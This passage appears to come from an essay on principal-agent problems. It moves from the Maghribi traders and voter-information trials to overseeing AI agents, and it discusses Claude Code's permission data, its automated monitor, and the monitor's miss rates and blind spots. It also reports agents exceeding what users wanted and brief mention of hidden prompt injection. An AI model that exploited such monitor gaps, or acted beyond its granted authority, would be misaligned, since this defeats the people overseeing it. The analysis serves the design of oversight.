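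Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They found no proof in the surviving documents that a coalition existed. The traders drew up formal partnerships, took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes appealed to the Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. They pointed out that collective punishment requires news of cheating to reach everyone quickly and accurately, which is much more than a single merchant needs to drop his own agent. In the later published version, they accepted that some traders had trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements informally.

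Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had always said the traders used courts. He saw the dispute as being about whether courts could keep a distant agent honest once he had the goods. He counted only four legal disputes about agency in the scholarship his critics cited, all in Jewish courts, and complained that the critics cited one case 13 times in their footnotes under nine different references.

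The two sides also disagree about individual letters. In one, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem suspected of embezzling another Maghribi's money, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. Greif's critics took the letter's mention of a "court" to mean a court of law. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather.

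The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. If so, a rumour could harm an innocent agent even after it was disproved. A guilty agent had a clearer way to regain work, since merchants would deal with him again once he had compensated his victim.

The documents come from a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often traders relied on courts or on reputation. Both sides now accept that reputation played some part, which shows that a principal can benefit from what others see. But shared news might not have been enough to support the trade without courts.

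### What happens when voters are told

Merchants who heard about a cheat could stop hiring him the same day, but voters have to wait for an election and then need enough other voters to agree with them. Brazil's audit lottery, which provided the evidence on term limits, also let Ferraz and Finan test how voters respond to information. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), they compared towns whose audit results came out before the 2004 municipal elections with towns audited only afterwards.

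Where the auditors found two cases of corruption, publishing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. Mayors with clean reports did better where radio could spread the news, so the audits also protected honest mayors.

Later trials were much less encouraging. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability*, combined the results of randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, a series known as Metaketa I. The teams told voters how their politicians had performed, and agreed on a joint analysis before seeing the results. On average, neither good news nor bad news changed how people voted.

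The Brazilian trial is the most surprising, because it took place in the same country as the audits. Boas, Hidalgo and Melo told voters in the state of Pernambuco when official auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. Brazilians said in a survey that they would punish a hypothetical mayor for rejected accounts, but the information had no detectable effect in the real election.

How the news spread may explain part of the contrast. A radio report reaches a whole town at once, and rival candidates can build a campaign around it. A voter who receives a leaflet at home doesn't know whether anyone else has read it. But the studies also differed in what information people received and when, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

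Information gives a principal a reason to revoke and a way to tell good agents from bad. It helps only if it is new to someone with the power to act and reaches that person in time. Even then, a voter who believes every candidate steals has no reason to switch candidates. Company boards see far more than voters do, but they also keep many poor chief executives.

### Detection delay

An AI agent can do a great deal of damage before anyone notices. Its total exposure is the sum of two delays, the time until someone discovers the problem and the time it then takes for the agent to lose access. Shorter token lifetimes reduce only the second delay.

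Suppose an agent places one bad order a minute, and on average half of its token's life remains when the manufacturer revokes its access.

| Time until someone notices | Bad orders with a 60-minute token | Bad orders with a 5-minute token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 7.5 | 79% |
| 1 hour | 90 | 62.5 | 31% |
| 1 day | 1,470 | 1,442.5 | 2% |

At $1,000 an order, the shorter token saves $27,500 in every row. That is most of the loss if someone notices within five minutes, but little of the $1.47 million lost if no one notices for a day. Noticing within an hour instead of a day would save $1.38 million, even with the longer token. A manufacturer that checks its orders once a day should improve its checks before it pays for faster revocation.

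Spending caps, like expiry, work even if nobody notices a problem. A cap of $20,000 a day would limit the loss to $20,000 for each day the problem went undetected. But it would also stop an honest agent from buying $50,000 of steel on a day when the factory needed it.

Suppliers see an AI agent's orders first, so they could act as fire alarms by reporting suspicious ones. They could also share news of agents that misbehave, as the Maghribi traders did. But a software company can relaunch the same agent under a new name more easily than a Maghribi trader could change his identity, so a shared blacklist would have to cover the company as well as the agent.

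### How people oversee AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. A careful reviewer would also accept most requests if most were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention as the requests pile up, and at that point they have formal authority over the agent but little real authority.

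Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' habits change with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

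Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, where the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal reverses a decision only if the loss is large enough to justify the disruption.

The figures are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. Experienced users may attempt harder work that needs more correction, and the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving by hand. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad actions users missed. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary steering that users would do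 even with a perfectly trustworthy agent.

Across the agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. But only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a user who noticed a problem late could often still repair it.

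Stepping in also requires someone to be watching. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but its longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who leaves during such a turn won't notice a problem until they return. Supervising several agents also makes problems harder to catch, because someone watching 20 agents that each act once a minute has only three seconds per action. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to establish how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

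The agent can provide some of the information itself. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Such questions help when the agent knows it is unsure, but they won't reveal a mistake it is confident about. Some agents also never check whether they still have authority.

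Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its argument is sound for routine work, because requiring a signature doesn't ensure that anyone reads what they sign. A separate approval still seems worth the delay for a large, irreversible payment, provided such requests are rare enough for people to read them.

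### Automated monitors

A program can check actions faster than any person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model acts as a monitor, reviewing the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it reviews it again, this time reasoning at length. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

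Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions.

| Test | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the monitor much less annoying and somewhat less safe. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

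Most blocked actions may still be harmless if dangerous ones are rare, as in the earlier false-alarm calculation. Anthropic's monitor therefore rejects only the blocked action and tells the agent to find a safer way. It stops the agent and calls in the user only after three rejections in a row or 20 in total. If no user is available, it ends the run.

This leniency gives a persistent agent more chances. If an agent tried three dangerous actions and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 43%. The monitor's errors may well be related, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Anthropic claims only that auto mode is better than having no checks, and says it isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

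SoundGate can judge only what reaches it, and the same is true of a monitor. Anthropic's monitor does not review the agent's edits to files within the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo them later.

A monitor that can block or stop an agent also holds delegated authority, so somebody must be able to revoke it. The agent shouldn't have that power. Anthropic's monitor has a rule against letting the agent change its own permission settings, and auto mode suspends broad permissions that would let the agent run commands without review. The software company that supplies the agent is also a poor choice, because it may be tempted to switch off a monitor that irritates its customers. The manufacturer should hold the power because it bears the losses. If it withdraws the monitor's authority, the agent should lose permission to take the actions the monitor checked until a replacement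 is running.

The manufacturer then needs to know whether the monitor works well, and a second monitor would raise the same question. It could instead use a small police patrol, in which an employee reviews a random sample of approved orders each week and plants a few forbidden ones, set up so that no supplier would fill them. Planted orders are especially useful if the monitor runs on a model from the same family as the agent, as Anthropic's did, because the two may share blind spots. If the monitor approved too many planted orders, the manufacturer could withdraw the monitor's power to approve large orders but still let it block them.
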